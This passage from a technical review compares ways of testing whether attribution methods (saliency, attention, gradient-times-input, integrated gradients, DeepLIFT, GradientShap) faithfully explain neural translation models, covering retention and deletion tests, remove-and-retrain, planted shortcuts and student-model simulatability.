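The masked model produced the same order, but saliency and attention were only 2% apart. For gradient-times-input, its perplexity was worse than that of guessing evenly among all 8,876 tokens. This can happen when a model is confident in wrong tokens, because perplexity rises sharply when the right token gets a tiny probability. The masked model's scores therefore partly measure how badly it performs when almost all of its input is hidden.

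Li and colleagues did not include a random ranking for comparison. A proxy can get some predictions right just by learning which target tokens are common, so a perplexity of 119.5 does not show that gradient-times-input ranks tokens better than chance.

They also tested RNN-Search, the older recurrent design that He and colleagues used. Prediction difference had a perplexity of 6.5 with the best proxy, saliency 7.8 and gradient-times-input 154.9. Saliency was much closer to prediction difference here than on the transformer, where its perplexity was almost twice as high. RNN-Search has no attention over the target prefix, so there is no comparable attention score.

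### Results on other tasks

The other five tasks used two smaller IWSLT datasets, with 229,000 and 237,000 sentence pairs, and three WMT datasets, with between 4.5 million and 40.8 million. All the results below are for transformers translating into English:

| Dataset | Model that makes the prediction | Prediction difference | Saliency | Attention | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
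| IWSLT Chinese | Masked original | 215.1 | 583.7 | 897.1 | 24,126 |
| | Self-attention proxy | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.8 | 180.9 |
| IWSLT French | Masked original | 55.3 | 271.0 | 359.6 | 44,287 |
| | Self-attention proxy | 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 155.4 |
| WMT German | Masked original | 1,118.2 | 2,827.7 | 1,862.3 | 6,678.1 |
| | Self-attention proxy | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 197.4 |
| WMT Chinese | Masked original | 165.3 | 435.2 | 336.4 | 1,615.5 |
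| | Self-attention proxy | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| WMT French | Masked original | 1,646.6 | 2,810.2 | 4,271.0 | 6,703.8 |
| | Self-attention proxy | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

The proxy ranked the methods in the same order on every task. The masked model ranked attention above saliency on WMT German–English and WMT Chinese–English, but its first and last places matched the proxy's on every task.

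Calculating gradients for every target token in the WMT training data would have taken a lot of compute, so Li and colleagues trained those proxies on samples of one million sentence pairs. On the Chinese–English data they tried samples of up to two million pairs, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

Keeping more tokens did not change the order of the methods either, although this test used only the self-attention proxy on IWSLT German–English. Perplexity fell for every method as $k$ grew. For prediction difference, saliency and attention, most of the drop came by $k = 2$.

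To check stability, Li and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples, with replacement, from the IWSLT Chinese–English test set and counted how many reproduced the order found on the full set. With samples 1% of the size of the test set, the proxies reproduced the order at least 97% of the time, and from 5% upwards they always did. The masked model reproduced it 53% of the time with the smallest samples and 75% with full-size ones. This instability is surprising because the masked model's perplexities for the transformer on this dataset were far apart. The check varied only the test sentences, so it does not show whether the order would stay the same if the translation model or the proxies were trained again from a different random start.

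The German–English order was also the same when the model translated freely instead of following a human reference, with perplexities of 4.7 for prediction difference, 8.2 for saliency, 11.5 for attention and 115.0 for gradient-times-input. The order did not change when the proxies had to predict the word in the human reference instead of the model's own choice, although every perplexity was higher.

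### What a proxy can learn from the kept tokens

Li and colleagues trust the proxies more than the masked model because the proxies' perplexities are lower and therefore closer to the minimum in the objective. That is a good reason to think the proxies estimate the objective better, but it doesn't show that the objective measures faithfulness.

If $Q$ could be any function at all, the minimum would be a conditional entropy:

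$$\min_{Q} \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log Q\big(f(c_t) \mid W_k(c_t)\big)\right] = H\big(f(c_t) \mid W_k(c_t)\big)$$

This is the uncertainty that remains about the model's choice once the kept tokens are known. Tokens can carry a lot of information about a choice without having caused it. In the earlier example of *zwei Hunde*, suppose the translation model took the plural only from the noun ending and an attribution method wrongly picked *zwei*. A proxy could still learn that *zwei* usually goes with an English plural, so the method would score well.

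The selection of tokens can also reveal the model's output. For example, a hypothetical method might pick the comma whenever the model chose "the" and the full stop whenever it chose "of". A proxy could learn this code and predict both words perfectly, even if the model had ignored the punctuation. None of the four methods works like this, but all except attention compute their scores for the token the model chose, so some information about that token could leak into the selection.

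The proxies may also favour methods that make consistent selections. Li and colleagues treated each combination of kept tokens and chosen token as a rule and counted the distinct rules in the German–English data:

| Method | Distinct rules | Share that occurred only once |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 1.62 million | 77% |
| Saliency | 1.89 million | 81% |
| Attention | 1.97 million | 84% |
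| Gradient-times-input | 2.62 million | 90% |

The order is the same as for perplexity, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why prediction difference did best. Repeated rules may reflect regularities that the translation model learned, but they are also easier for any proxy to learn, whatever the translation model does.

The masked original model avoids these problems because it never trains on the selections, but masking gives it input unlike its training data. The two versions can go wrong for different reasons, so results they agree on are more convincing. In both, saliency does far better than signed gradient-times-input on all six tasks, but whether it beats attention depends on the version.

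Li and colleagues did not test gradient-times-input with a norm, so its poor scores may come from summing signed values rather than from multiplying the gradient by the embedding.

The perplexities also depend on both the source tokens and the target-prefix tokens that a method keeps. Moradi and colleagues note that function words depend mostly on the target prefix, so for these words the kept prefix token may matter more than the kept source token. A method could pick the best source tokens and still get a worse perplexity because it picked worse prefix tokens. Li and colleagues do not report perplexities for source tokens alone.

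### Whether the test favours prediction difference

Prediction difference has a built-in advantage in a one-token deletion test. Zhou and Shah (2022), who call the method occlusion, prove in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that no other ranking can beat it on two measures based on removing single tokens.

The proof does not cover retention tests. Prediction difference removes a single token, whereas Li and colleagues removed almost all of them. In the three-token example, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ can replace each other, prediction difference ranked $x_3$ first, although $x_3$ was the worst token to keep on its own. Prediction difference can therefore score poorly on a retention test when a sentence repeats information.

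Zhou and Shah also measured retention for a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Lower is better:

| Ranking | Retention |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.034 |
| Occlusion | 0.040 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.044 |
| Saliency (L2 norm) | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.212 |

SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered versions of the sentence, both did better than occlusion. So the definition of prediction difference does not fully explain why it ranked first in translation. But Li and colleagues compared it with only three other methods, and integrated gradients came close to it on the film reviews.

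### Adding tokens until the prediction returns

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, ran a later retention test that includes integrated gradients. Instead of fixing $k$, they started with almost no context and added tokens in ranked order until the model's top prediction matched the original one. A better ranking should need fewer tokens. The ideal is the smallest set of source tokens $S_x$ and prefix tokens $S_y$ that meets this condition:

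$$\min_{S_x,\, S_y} \; |S_x| + |S_y| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{y'} \; p(y' \mid x_{S_x}, y_{S_y}) = y_t$$

To handle the unfamiliar inputs, they fine-tuned the translation model on incomplete ones. Half the time, the model saw the full context. Otherwise, they dropped each token with probability $1 - 1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the sequence, which leaves about one token on average. BLEU stayed at 34.8.

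This is a good compromise between the two versions used by Li and colleagues. The model being explained makes the predictions itself, and it has been fine-tuned on sparse input. Because the tokens were dropped at random, the model could not learn to exploit patterns in which tokens a particular attribution method keeps. However, the results describe the fine-tuned model, which may rely on different tokens than an ordinary model does.

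Vafa and colleagues also built a test with known distractors. They translated sentences separately, then joined random pairs of source sentences and the corresponding pairs of translations. Each translation came from its own source sentence, so tokens from the other sentence should not be needed to explain it. They counted how many such tokens each ranking included. The results for source tokens in German–English translation were:

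| Ranking | Average source words needed | Average distractor tokens | Selections with at least one distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (L2 norm) | 10.2 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Attention, all layers | 10.7 | 0.58 | 8% |
| Attention, last layer | 10.8 | 0.63 | 9% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3 | 2.08 | 23% |
| Gradient-times-input | 13.2 | 6.25 | 42% |
| Greedy search | 4.9 | 0.12 | 9% |

The word counts and the distractor counts come from different sentences. Saliency did best on both, followed by integrated gradients and then gradient-times-input. The differences in words needed are fairly small, and there is no random ranking for comparison. The distractor results separate the methods much more clearly. A model that reads two joined sentences might really use a token from the wrong one, but that cannot explain the gap between 6% and 42%, because all the rankings are for the same model.

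Unlike the test with $k = 1$, the number of words needed can depend on words ranked below the first. If two source words are necessary and a method ranks them first and twelfth, it needs twelve words, even though its top choice was right. Saliency beat gradient-times-input on both kinds of test, so its advantage does not depend only on the top-ranked token.

Integrated gradients did worse than attention here, although it did better in the deletion tests by He and colleagues. He and colleagues ranked words by their importance to the whole translation, while Vafa and colleagues ranked them separately for each target word. Vafa and colleagues also used 50 steps for integrated gradients in translation, compared with 300 in the deletion tests. They specify an L2 norm for saliency but no reduction for the other two gradient-based methods, so signed sums may again explain part of the gap.

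The methods also ranked differently on the film reviews, with integrated gradients well ahead of saliency. Classification results are therefore a poor guide to which method will do best in translation.

Greedy search adds whichever token raises the probability of the original prediction the most, so it directly optimizes for the test's goal. Its result is most useful for showing how much the other rankings could improve. Vafa and colleagues could find the true minimum number of tokens needed for 40 short examples with the language model GPT-2. Greedy search needed 1.2 times that minimum, saliency 4.1 times, integrated gradients 5.2 times and gradient-times-input 7.4 times. On the larger set of GPT-2 examples, the three gradient-based methods came in the same order with and without fine-tuning on incomplete inputs.

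### DeepLIFT and GradientShap

No known retention test covers DeepLIFT or GradientShap in translation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* includes DeepLIFT but does not test translation. It also identifies a problem with "soft" retention tests, which keep each token at random with a probability that depends on its score.

Suppose two methods rank three tokens in the same order, but one gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the test used these scores directly as the probabilities of keeping each token, it would keep 2.4 tokens on average for the first method and 0.6 for the second. The first would probably look better only because the model received more of the sentence. Rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the input fixes this. A test with a fixed $k$, like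 the one by Li and colleagues, avoids the problem because it keeps the same number of tokens for every method.

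## Whether a fall in quality after removal shows reliance

When a translation gets worse after a researcher removes the highest-ranked source words, the model's reliance on those words is only one possible explanation. The damaged sentence is also unlike the model's training data, the human reference still contains the missing content, and a shorter output loses BLEU for its length alone. The result can also depend on what replaces the missing words and on whether a ranking method was designed to do well on the test. Most experiments on these problems used image or text classifiers, so they are indirect evidence about translation.

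### Sentences with missing words

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested an image classifier that correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, and the original model failed mainly because it had never seen images like these.

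Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the removal caused the drop for a given trained model. They object that the size of the drop depends partly on accidents such as the model's random starting weights, because the model has learned nothing about inputs with gaps. In their example, a model is trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token always gives the model the same input, which never occurred in training, so every word's importance depends on the model's arbitrary response to that input.

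Comparing a ranking with random removal, the usual answer to this problem, cancels the effect of the gaps left by deleted words only if both leave equally strange sentences. Deleting a verb is more likely to leave a strange sentence than deleting an adjective, so a ranking that favours verbs could beat random removal partly because it leaves stranger sentences.

### Removing words and retraining the model

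Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They ranked the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trained five models from scratch on each version of the data. A good ranking should lower the models' accuracy more than random removal does.

They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They removed the informative features last, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the 12 uninformative features (75%) were gone.

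On three image datasets, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random removal under ROAR, although both had seemed to work without retraining. Squaring the scores, which removes their signs, made both methods slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues also trained models on only the top-ranked pixels, but found little difference between the methods. Li and colleagues did find clear differences when they trained proxy models on the kept tokens.

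Repeated information is a problem for ROAR. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a new model can still recognise the positive sentiment from "liked" after "great" has gone. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore made the procedure recursive:

1. Train a model and use it to rank the tokens.
2. Mask the top 10%.
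3. Train a new model on the masked data.
4. Use the new model to rank the remaining tokens, and mask the next 10%.
5. Repeat until all the tokens are masked.

Let $p(m)$ be the model's performance when a share $m$ of the tokens is masked, and $b(m)$ its performance when the same share is masked at random. The score is the area between the two curves as a share of the largest area possible:

$$F = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(m) - p(m)\big)\, dm}{\int_0^1 \big(b(m) - b(1)\big)\, dm}$$

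A score of zero or less means that the ranking was no better than random. These are the scores, in percent, for an LSTM model and for RoBERTa, a transformer:

| Classification task | LSTM: saliency | LSTM: gradient-times-input | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: saliency | RoBERTa: gradient-times-input | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia (medical records) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
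| Diabetes (medical records) | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SST (film reviews) | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| SNLI (natural language inference) | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-1 (artificial questions) | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 (artificial questions) | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
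| bAbI-3 (artificial questions) | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

On RoBERTa, saliency beat gradient-times-input on all eight tasks, although the confidence intervals overlap on three of them. On the LSTM, it did so on only four. Integrated gradients was the best of the three on some tasks and the worst on others. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so these results don't show which method is best for translation. The way gradients were reduced to scores may also have contributed to the differences between saliency and gradient-times-input, because their saliency scores use an L2 norm, while their gradient-times-input scores are equivalent to signed sums.

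Masking can also leak the right answer. If a method marks "bad" as the reason for a negative label, "bad" disappears from the negative reviews. A new model trained on the masked reviews can then learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make a method look worse than it is, but not better.

The main objection to retraining is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable, but the new model might also lose accuracy because it lacks information that the original never used. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an architecture rather than one particular trained model.

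A better ROAR score may not mean that an attribution map contains more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered maps for image classifiers without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about the model. The scores often improved anyway, apparently because ROAR gives blurry maps better scores. It is unclear whether anything similar happens with text.

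Retraining translation models would also take a lot of compute. Comparing five methods and a random ranking at nine levels of masking, with five training runs for each combination, would mean training 270 models, and the recursive version would need new attribution maps for the whole training set at every level.

A solution that takes less compute is to train one model on text with missing tokens. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training example with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on text with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points. The deletion scores also changed, and on natural language inference LIME's lead over integrated gradients shrank from 48 points to 32. Vafa and colleagues used the same idea when fine-tuning for translation.

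*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines this kind of training with the recursive test. It re-ranks the tokens after each round of masking, but uses the same model throughout and checks whether the masked text still resembles the training data. This tests the model being explained, but that model must have been trained on masked text.

### References that contain the missing content

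Suppose the source is "Der alte Mann verkaufte gestern sein kleines Haus in Berlin" and the reference is "The old man sold his small house in Berlin yesterday". If a researcher deletes *kleines*, a perfect translator would write "The old man sold his house in Berlin yesterday". This is a flawless translation of the remaining words, but it has lost a third of its BLEU score. Leaving out the final punctuation, the score is

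$$100 \cdot e^{1 - 10/9} \cdot \left(\frac{9}{9} \cdot \frac{7}{8} \cdot \frac{5}{7} \cdot \frac{3}{6}\right)^{1/4} \approx 66.9$$

The fall correctly shows that the translator relied on *kleines* to produce "small", but its size also depends on where "small" appears in the reference. If the researcher deletes *gestern* instead, the output is "The old man sold his small house in Berlin", which scores 89.5. This is a fall of only 10.5 BLEU points, compared with 33 for deleting *kleines*, although each deletion removes one English word. "Small" is in the middle of the reference, so losing it breaks up more runs of words than losing "yesterday", which is at the end. Pooling the counts over many sentences reduces this effect, but a ranking that favours words with translations in the middle of the sentence would still have an advantage.

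One remedy is to replace the reference with the model's own original translation. Every sentence then starts with a score of 100, and any change lowers it, even if the original translation was wrong. Here, though, the original translation matched the reference, so the two deletions still lower the score by 33 and 10.5 points.

The other remedy is to measure the probability of the original translation before and after the removal. If deleting *kleines* lowers the probability of "small" from 0.8 to 0.001 and changes nothing else, the translation's log probability falls by $\ln 800 \approx 6.7$. The same change for "yesterday" lowers it by the same amount, regardless of the word's position. The researcher can also see which target words became less likely. However, one very unlikely word can dominate the total, and the fixed prefix may hide some of the removal's effect.

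Probability is the better measure for comparing attribution methods because it is the quantity they explain. BLEU against the original translation is a useful second check on how removal affects the translations the model generates freely.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* uses a third measure, which compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary. For probabilities $p_i$ before the removal and $p'_i$ after it, the Hellinger distance is

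$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance is 0 if no probability changes and 1 if no token has a probability above 0 both before and after the removal. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 before the removal and 0.6, 0 and 0.4 after it. A test based only on the first token would show no effect, but the Hellinger distance is 0.63. The distance is more sensitive than that test, but it also counts changes among words that the model was not going to choose.

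### Shorter translations

Even a slightly shorter translation loses BLEU through the brevity penalty. With a 20-word reference, an 18-word output has a penalty of

$$e^{1 - 20/18} \approx 0.895$$

so it loses about a tenth of its score even if every word in it is right. A 15-word output loses 28%.

Comparing top-ranked removal with random removal cancels this effect only if both shorten the output equally. They may not, since integrated gradients gave high scores to words that produce several target words. Suppose the outputs average 14 words after top-ranked removal and 16 after random removal, and the n-gram precisions have a geometric mean of 20% in both cases. The BLEU scores are then 13.0 and 15.6. Length alone causes this gap of about 2.5 points, which is larger than the lead of about 1 BLEU that integrated gradients had over attention in the tests by He and colleagues.

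Researchers can check for this by reporting the brevity penalty and the precisions separately. Measuring the probability of a fixed translation avoids the problem, because the translation's length never changes.

### Ways of removing a word

A researcher can delete a word, replace it with a mask or unknown-word token, or set its embedding to zero. Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers by removing random tokens and measuring how much accuracy fell. Each method removed the same tokens, so a larger fall meant that the method had produced stranger inputs.

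The two best options were a mask token and an attention mask, which stops the model from attending to the removed tokens. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. Deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did. Averaging predictions over plausible replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. These differences almost disappeared in the models trained on inputs with gaps.

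The experiment did not compare attribution methods, so it does not show that the kind of removal changes their ranking. But it raises that possibility for the translation tests by He and colleagues, who mostly used zero embeddings. Their comparison of three kinds of removal is reassuring, since integrated gradients ranked first with all of them.

Some kinds of removal may still favour particular methods. Replacing tokens with zero embeddings may favour integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and replacing them with unknown-word tokens may similarly favour integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientShap when they use Inseq's default baseline.

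Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft perturbation, which removes part of every word instead of removing a few words entirely. The soft deletion test sets each number in a word's embedding to zero with probability $a$, where $a$ is the word's score between 0 and 1. A word with a score of 0.75 and a 512-dimensional embedding would lose 384 numbers on average. The soft retention test instead keeps each number with probability $a$.

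They judged each test by how often it gave an attribution method a better result than random scores. These are the averages over four classification tasks:

| Test | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 0.358 | 0.428 | 0.372 |
| Soft deletion | 0.526 | 0.516 | 0.561 |
| Ordinary retention | 0.300 | 0.368 | 0.294 |
| Soft retention | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.441 |

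The ranking of the methods depends on the test. Integrated gradients came out ahead in ordinary deletion, while DeepLIFT did in soft deletion. Zhao and Aletras prefer the soft tests because real methods beat random scores more often in them. But this assumes that the methods are better than random, which a deletion test should help establish. Even in soft deletion, the real method beat random scores only slightly more than half the time.

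Soft tests can also favour a method simply because its scores are higher, as in the earlier retention example. This could affect the ratings in *Noiser* (2025), which adds soft deletion and retention results to rate attributions for large language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects for differences in score size by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score is the same for every method. For example, $\alpha = 0.5$ turns scores of 0.81 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.5, which raises the average from 0.53 to 0.70 and keeps the order the same. After this correction, no method dominated the soft retention test on Llama and Mistral models.

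That 2026 work also runs a version of the test that keeps the attention weights from the original input. Normally, removing a word also makes the model redistribute its attention among the remaining words. Holding the weights fixed separates the effect of losing the word's content from the effect of this redistribution. The same approach could work for cross-attention in translation.

### Rankings designed to do well on the test

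If a deletion score defines a good ranking, a researcher can search for the ranking with the best score. Zhou and Shah did this with beam search, maximising the deletion score minus the retention score. Their program tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each one with every remaining word, and repeats until all the words have a rank. On a RoBERTa model that classified film reviews, its rankings had a deletion score of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.525 for integrated gradients, 0.327 for saliency and 0.218 for random rankings.

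A high score may mean little if the search has only found inputs that happen to confuse the model. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. The search had not optimised the share of words they had to remove before the prediction changed, but its share was still the lowest at 25%, followed by LIME's at 28%. When they added noise to the rankings, the search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but stayed the highest. They conclude that anyone who accepts these tests as a measure of quality should use the search directly.

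Hase and colleagues report contrary evidence. They gave every method about 1,000 passes through the model and found that a random search usually beat LIME on retention. But the random search's retention score on natural language inference worsened from −1.5 to 15.4 (lower is better) when the model had been trained to expect gaps. Part of its success on the ordinary model therefore seems to have come from exploiting unfamiliar inputs. Zhou and Shah's noise test could not reveal this, because it changed the rankings and not the model.

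In translation, this objection applies mainly to methods that score words by removing them, such as erasure and prediction difference. The five gradient-based methods never use the deletion score. A researcher could still introduce the problem by choosing the reduction or baseline that scores best on the test sentences, and should therefore make these choices on separate sentences.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

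Another way to test an attribution method is to train a model that has to rely on a known token. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for text classification by inserting made-up tokens into real sentences. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the others, the label depended on a token that counted only when another was present, or on the order of two tokens.

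They added these examples to the ordinary training data and then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On sentences where only the planted tokens determined the label, the models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained without the planted examples were right 50% of the time, which is chance. The models trained with them therefore relied on the planted tokens.

The score is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top, looking at one token for the simplest shortcut and two for the others. The table gives the range over three datasets:

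| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient-times-input (signed sum) | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |

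On BERT, saliency found almost every planted token, while gradient-times-input and integrated gradients did much worse. Saliency's result depended on reducing the gradient with a norm, and taking the signed mean instead lowered the scores to between 0.38 and 0.45. On the LSTM, the other two methods usually did better. Saliency scored about 0.5 for two-token shortcuts, which is what a method would get by finding one of the two tokens each time.

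Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored identically on BERT for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This is surprising for a nonlinear model, and Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so the result needs repeating.

Zhou and Shah ran similar tests on film reviews by adding or replacing ordinary words and phrases. Saliency found more of the planted words than integrated gradients in five of six versions, although integrated gradients had done much better in their deletion tests. Zhou and Shah suggest that a deletion test can miss a planted word when removing it does not turn the sentence into an example of the other class. One method can therefore do better than another in a deletion test and still be worse at finding the words a model is known to use.

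Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the alternatives they reviewed, but warn that a model may behave very differently on sentences with a shortcut than on ordinary ones. In translation, it is also rare for a single token to determine the whole output.

Vafa and colleagues used a similar idea in their joined-sentence test for translation, but with tokens known to be irrelevant instead of tokens known to matter. Saliency also did best in that test. None of these tests included DeepLIFT or GradientShap.

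## Tests that train a second model on the attribution maps

Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared all five methods in translation without removing any source words. They gave each method's attribution maps to a second translation model, the student, and measured how much the maps helped it reproduce a given translation. GradientShap's maps helped least, the other four methods usually had similar scores, and attention helped more than any of the five. But each map also contains information about the translation the student has to produce, so a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

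### How the student receives the maps

The test builds on simulatability, the idea that a good explanation should help someone predict what a model will do. In earlier versions, people guessed a model's output first without explanations and then with them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues replaced the people with a student model, as Pruthi and colleagues had done for text classification in 2022. The test has five steps:

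1. Give a trained teacher model a source sentence and a translation, and use Inseq to compute an attribution map for the pair.
2. Reduce each vector in the map to one number with the L2 norm.
3. Rescale each column so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1.
4. Train a student from scratch on source sentences, translations and maps.
5. Give the student new source sentences with their maps, let it translate them, and compare the results with the translations used to compute the maps.

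The translation in step 1 can be a human reference or the teacher's own output. The teacher's output is better for studying faithfulness, because the map then explains words the teacher chose. In both cases, the baseline is an unmodified student, which is the same model trained without maps.

The teachers were Marian-MT, which has a separate model of about 74 million parameters for each language pair, and mBART, a multilingual model with 610 million. The student had the same architecture as Marian-MT but was trained on only 220,000 sentence pairs per language. The teachers were trained on more data, so their maps could contain information about translation that the student could not get from its own training set.

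For source token $i$ and target token $t$, the rescaling in step 3 is

$$e'_{i,t} = \frac{e_{i,t} - \min_j e_{j,t}}{\max_j e_{j,t} - \min_j e_{j,t}}$$

The formula turns a column of (0.9, 0.5, 0.4) into (1, 0.2, 0). It turns (0.52, 0.51, 0.50) into (1, 0.5, 0), so scores that were almost equal end up far apart. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose it because it preserves the order and relative spacing of the scores within a column. In a limited trial, it also gave better results than a softmax. They found that taking each vector's L2 norm always worked better than averaging the vector.

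### Four ways of combining a map with attention

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried four ways of changing the student's attention scores $A$ before the softmax turns them into weights. This invented example has three tokens with attention scores of 2, 1 and −1 and rescaled map scores $E'$ of 1, 0.5 and 0:

| Operator | New score | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
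| No map | $A$ | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Addition | $A + E'$ | 80.6% | 18.0% | 1.5% |
| Multiplication | $A \times E'$ | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| Averaging | $(A + E')/2$ | 62.2% | 29.4% | 8.4% |
| Replacement | $E'$ | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Multiplication can raise the weight of a token whose map score is near zero, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe it as a gate that suppresses such tokens. In the example, the third token has a map score of 0, but its weight rises from 3.5% to 10.0% because multiplication changes its attention score from −1 to 0.

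Multiplication nevertheless gave the best results in the encoder, and averaging was almost always the worst. A likely reason is that multiplication lets the student amplify the map. If the student learns the same large attention score $c$ for every token, the new scores are $cE'$. Suppose one token in a 20-token sentence has a map score of 1 and the rest have 0. With replacement, that token gets only 12.5% of the attention:

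$$\frac{e}{e + 19} \approx 0.125$$

With multiplication and $c = 10$, it gets 99.9%. Averaging, by contrast, gives the map half the influence it has under addition, because the student can double its own scores to offset the division by two but cannot double the map.

The maps can go into the decoder's cross-attention or into the encoder's self-attention, which links source tokens to one another. Cross-attention is the natural place because its weights, like the map, form a source-by-target table. The encoder's table is source-by-source, so in an earlier version of the test, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, padded the map with zeros to make it fit.

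As a result, the encoder treats a target position as if it were a source position. For example, the German sentence "Ich habe das Buch gelesen" translates to "I have read the book". A good map has a high score for *gelesen* (source position 5) and "read" (target position 3). In the encoder, this score changes the attention between the fifth and third source words, *gelesen* and *das*. Those two words have no special connection, but the student can learn that a link between positions 5 and 3 means that the fifth source word translates to the third target word, and so use the map to order the words in its translation.

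### Results for the teacher's own translations

These are the BLEU scores for reproducing Marian-MT's own translations into English, with multiplication in the encoder:

| Map given to the student | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified student) | 54.55 | 53.38 | 59.45 |
| GradientShap | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 66.3 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient-times-input | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
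| Saliency | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Gradient-times-input at the encoder's last layer | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Attention | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |

The most stable result is that GradientShap ranks last. It has the lowest BLEU of the five methods in all 48 encoder comparisons, which vary the language, the teacher, the target translation, the operator and the number of attention heads. Nourbakhsh and colleagues do not report how many random samples they used. If they used Inseq's default of five, sampling noise could explain the result, and more samples might bring GradientShap close to integrated gradients.

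DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input also score similarly, differing by 0.2 BLEU for German, 0.7 for French and 0.3 for Arabic. Differences this small would be expected if the software applied few of DeepLIFT's special rules.

Integrated gradients' lead is much less reliable. It beats saliency by 0.7 BLEU for German and 2.4 for French, but for Arabic it ranks fourth of the five methods, 0.5 BLEU behind DeepLIFT.

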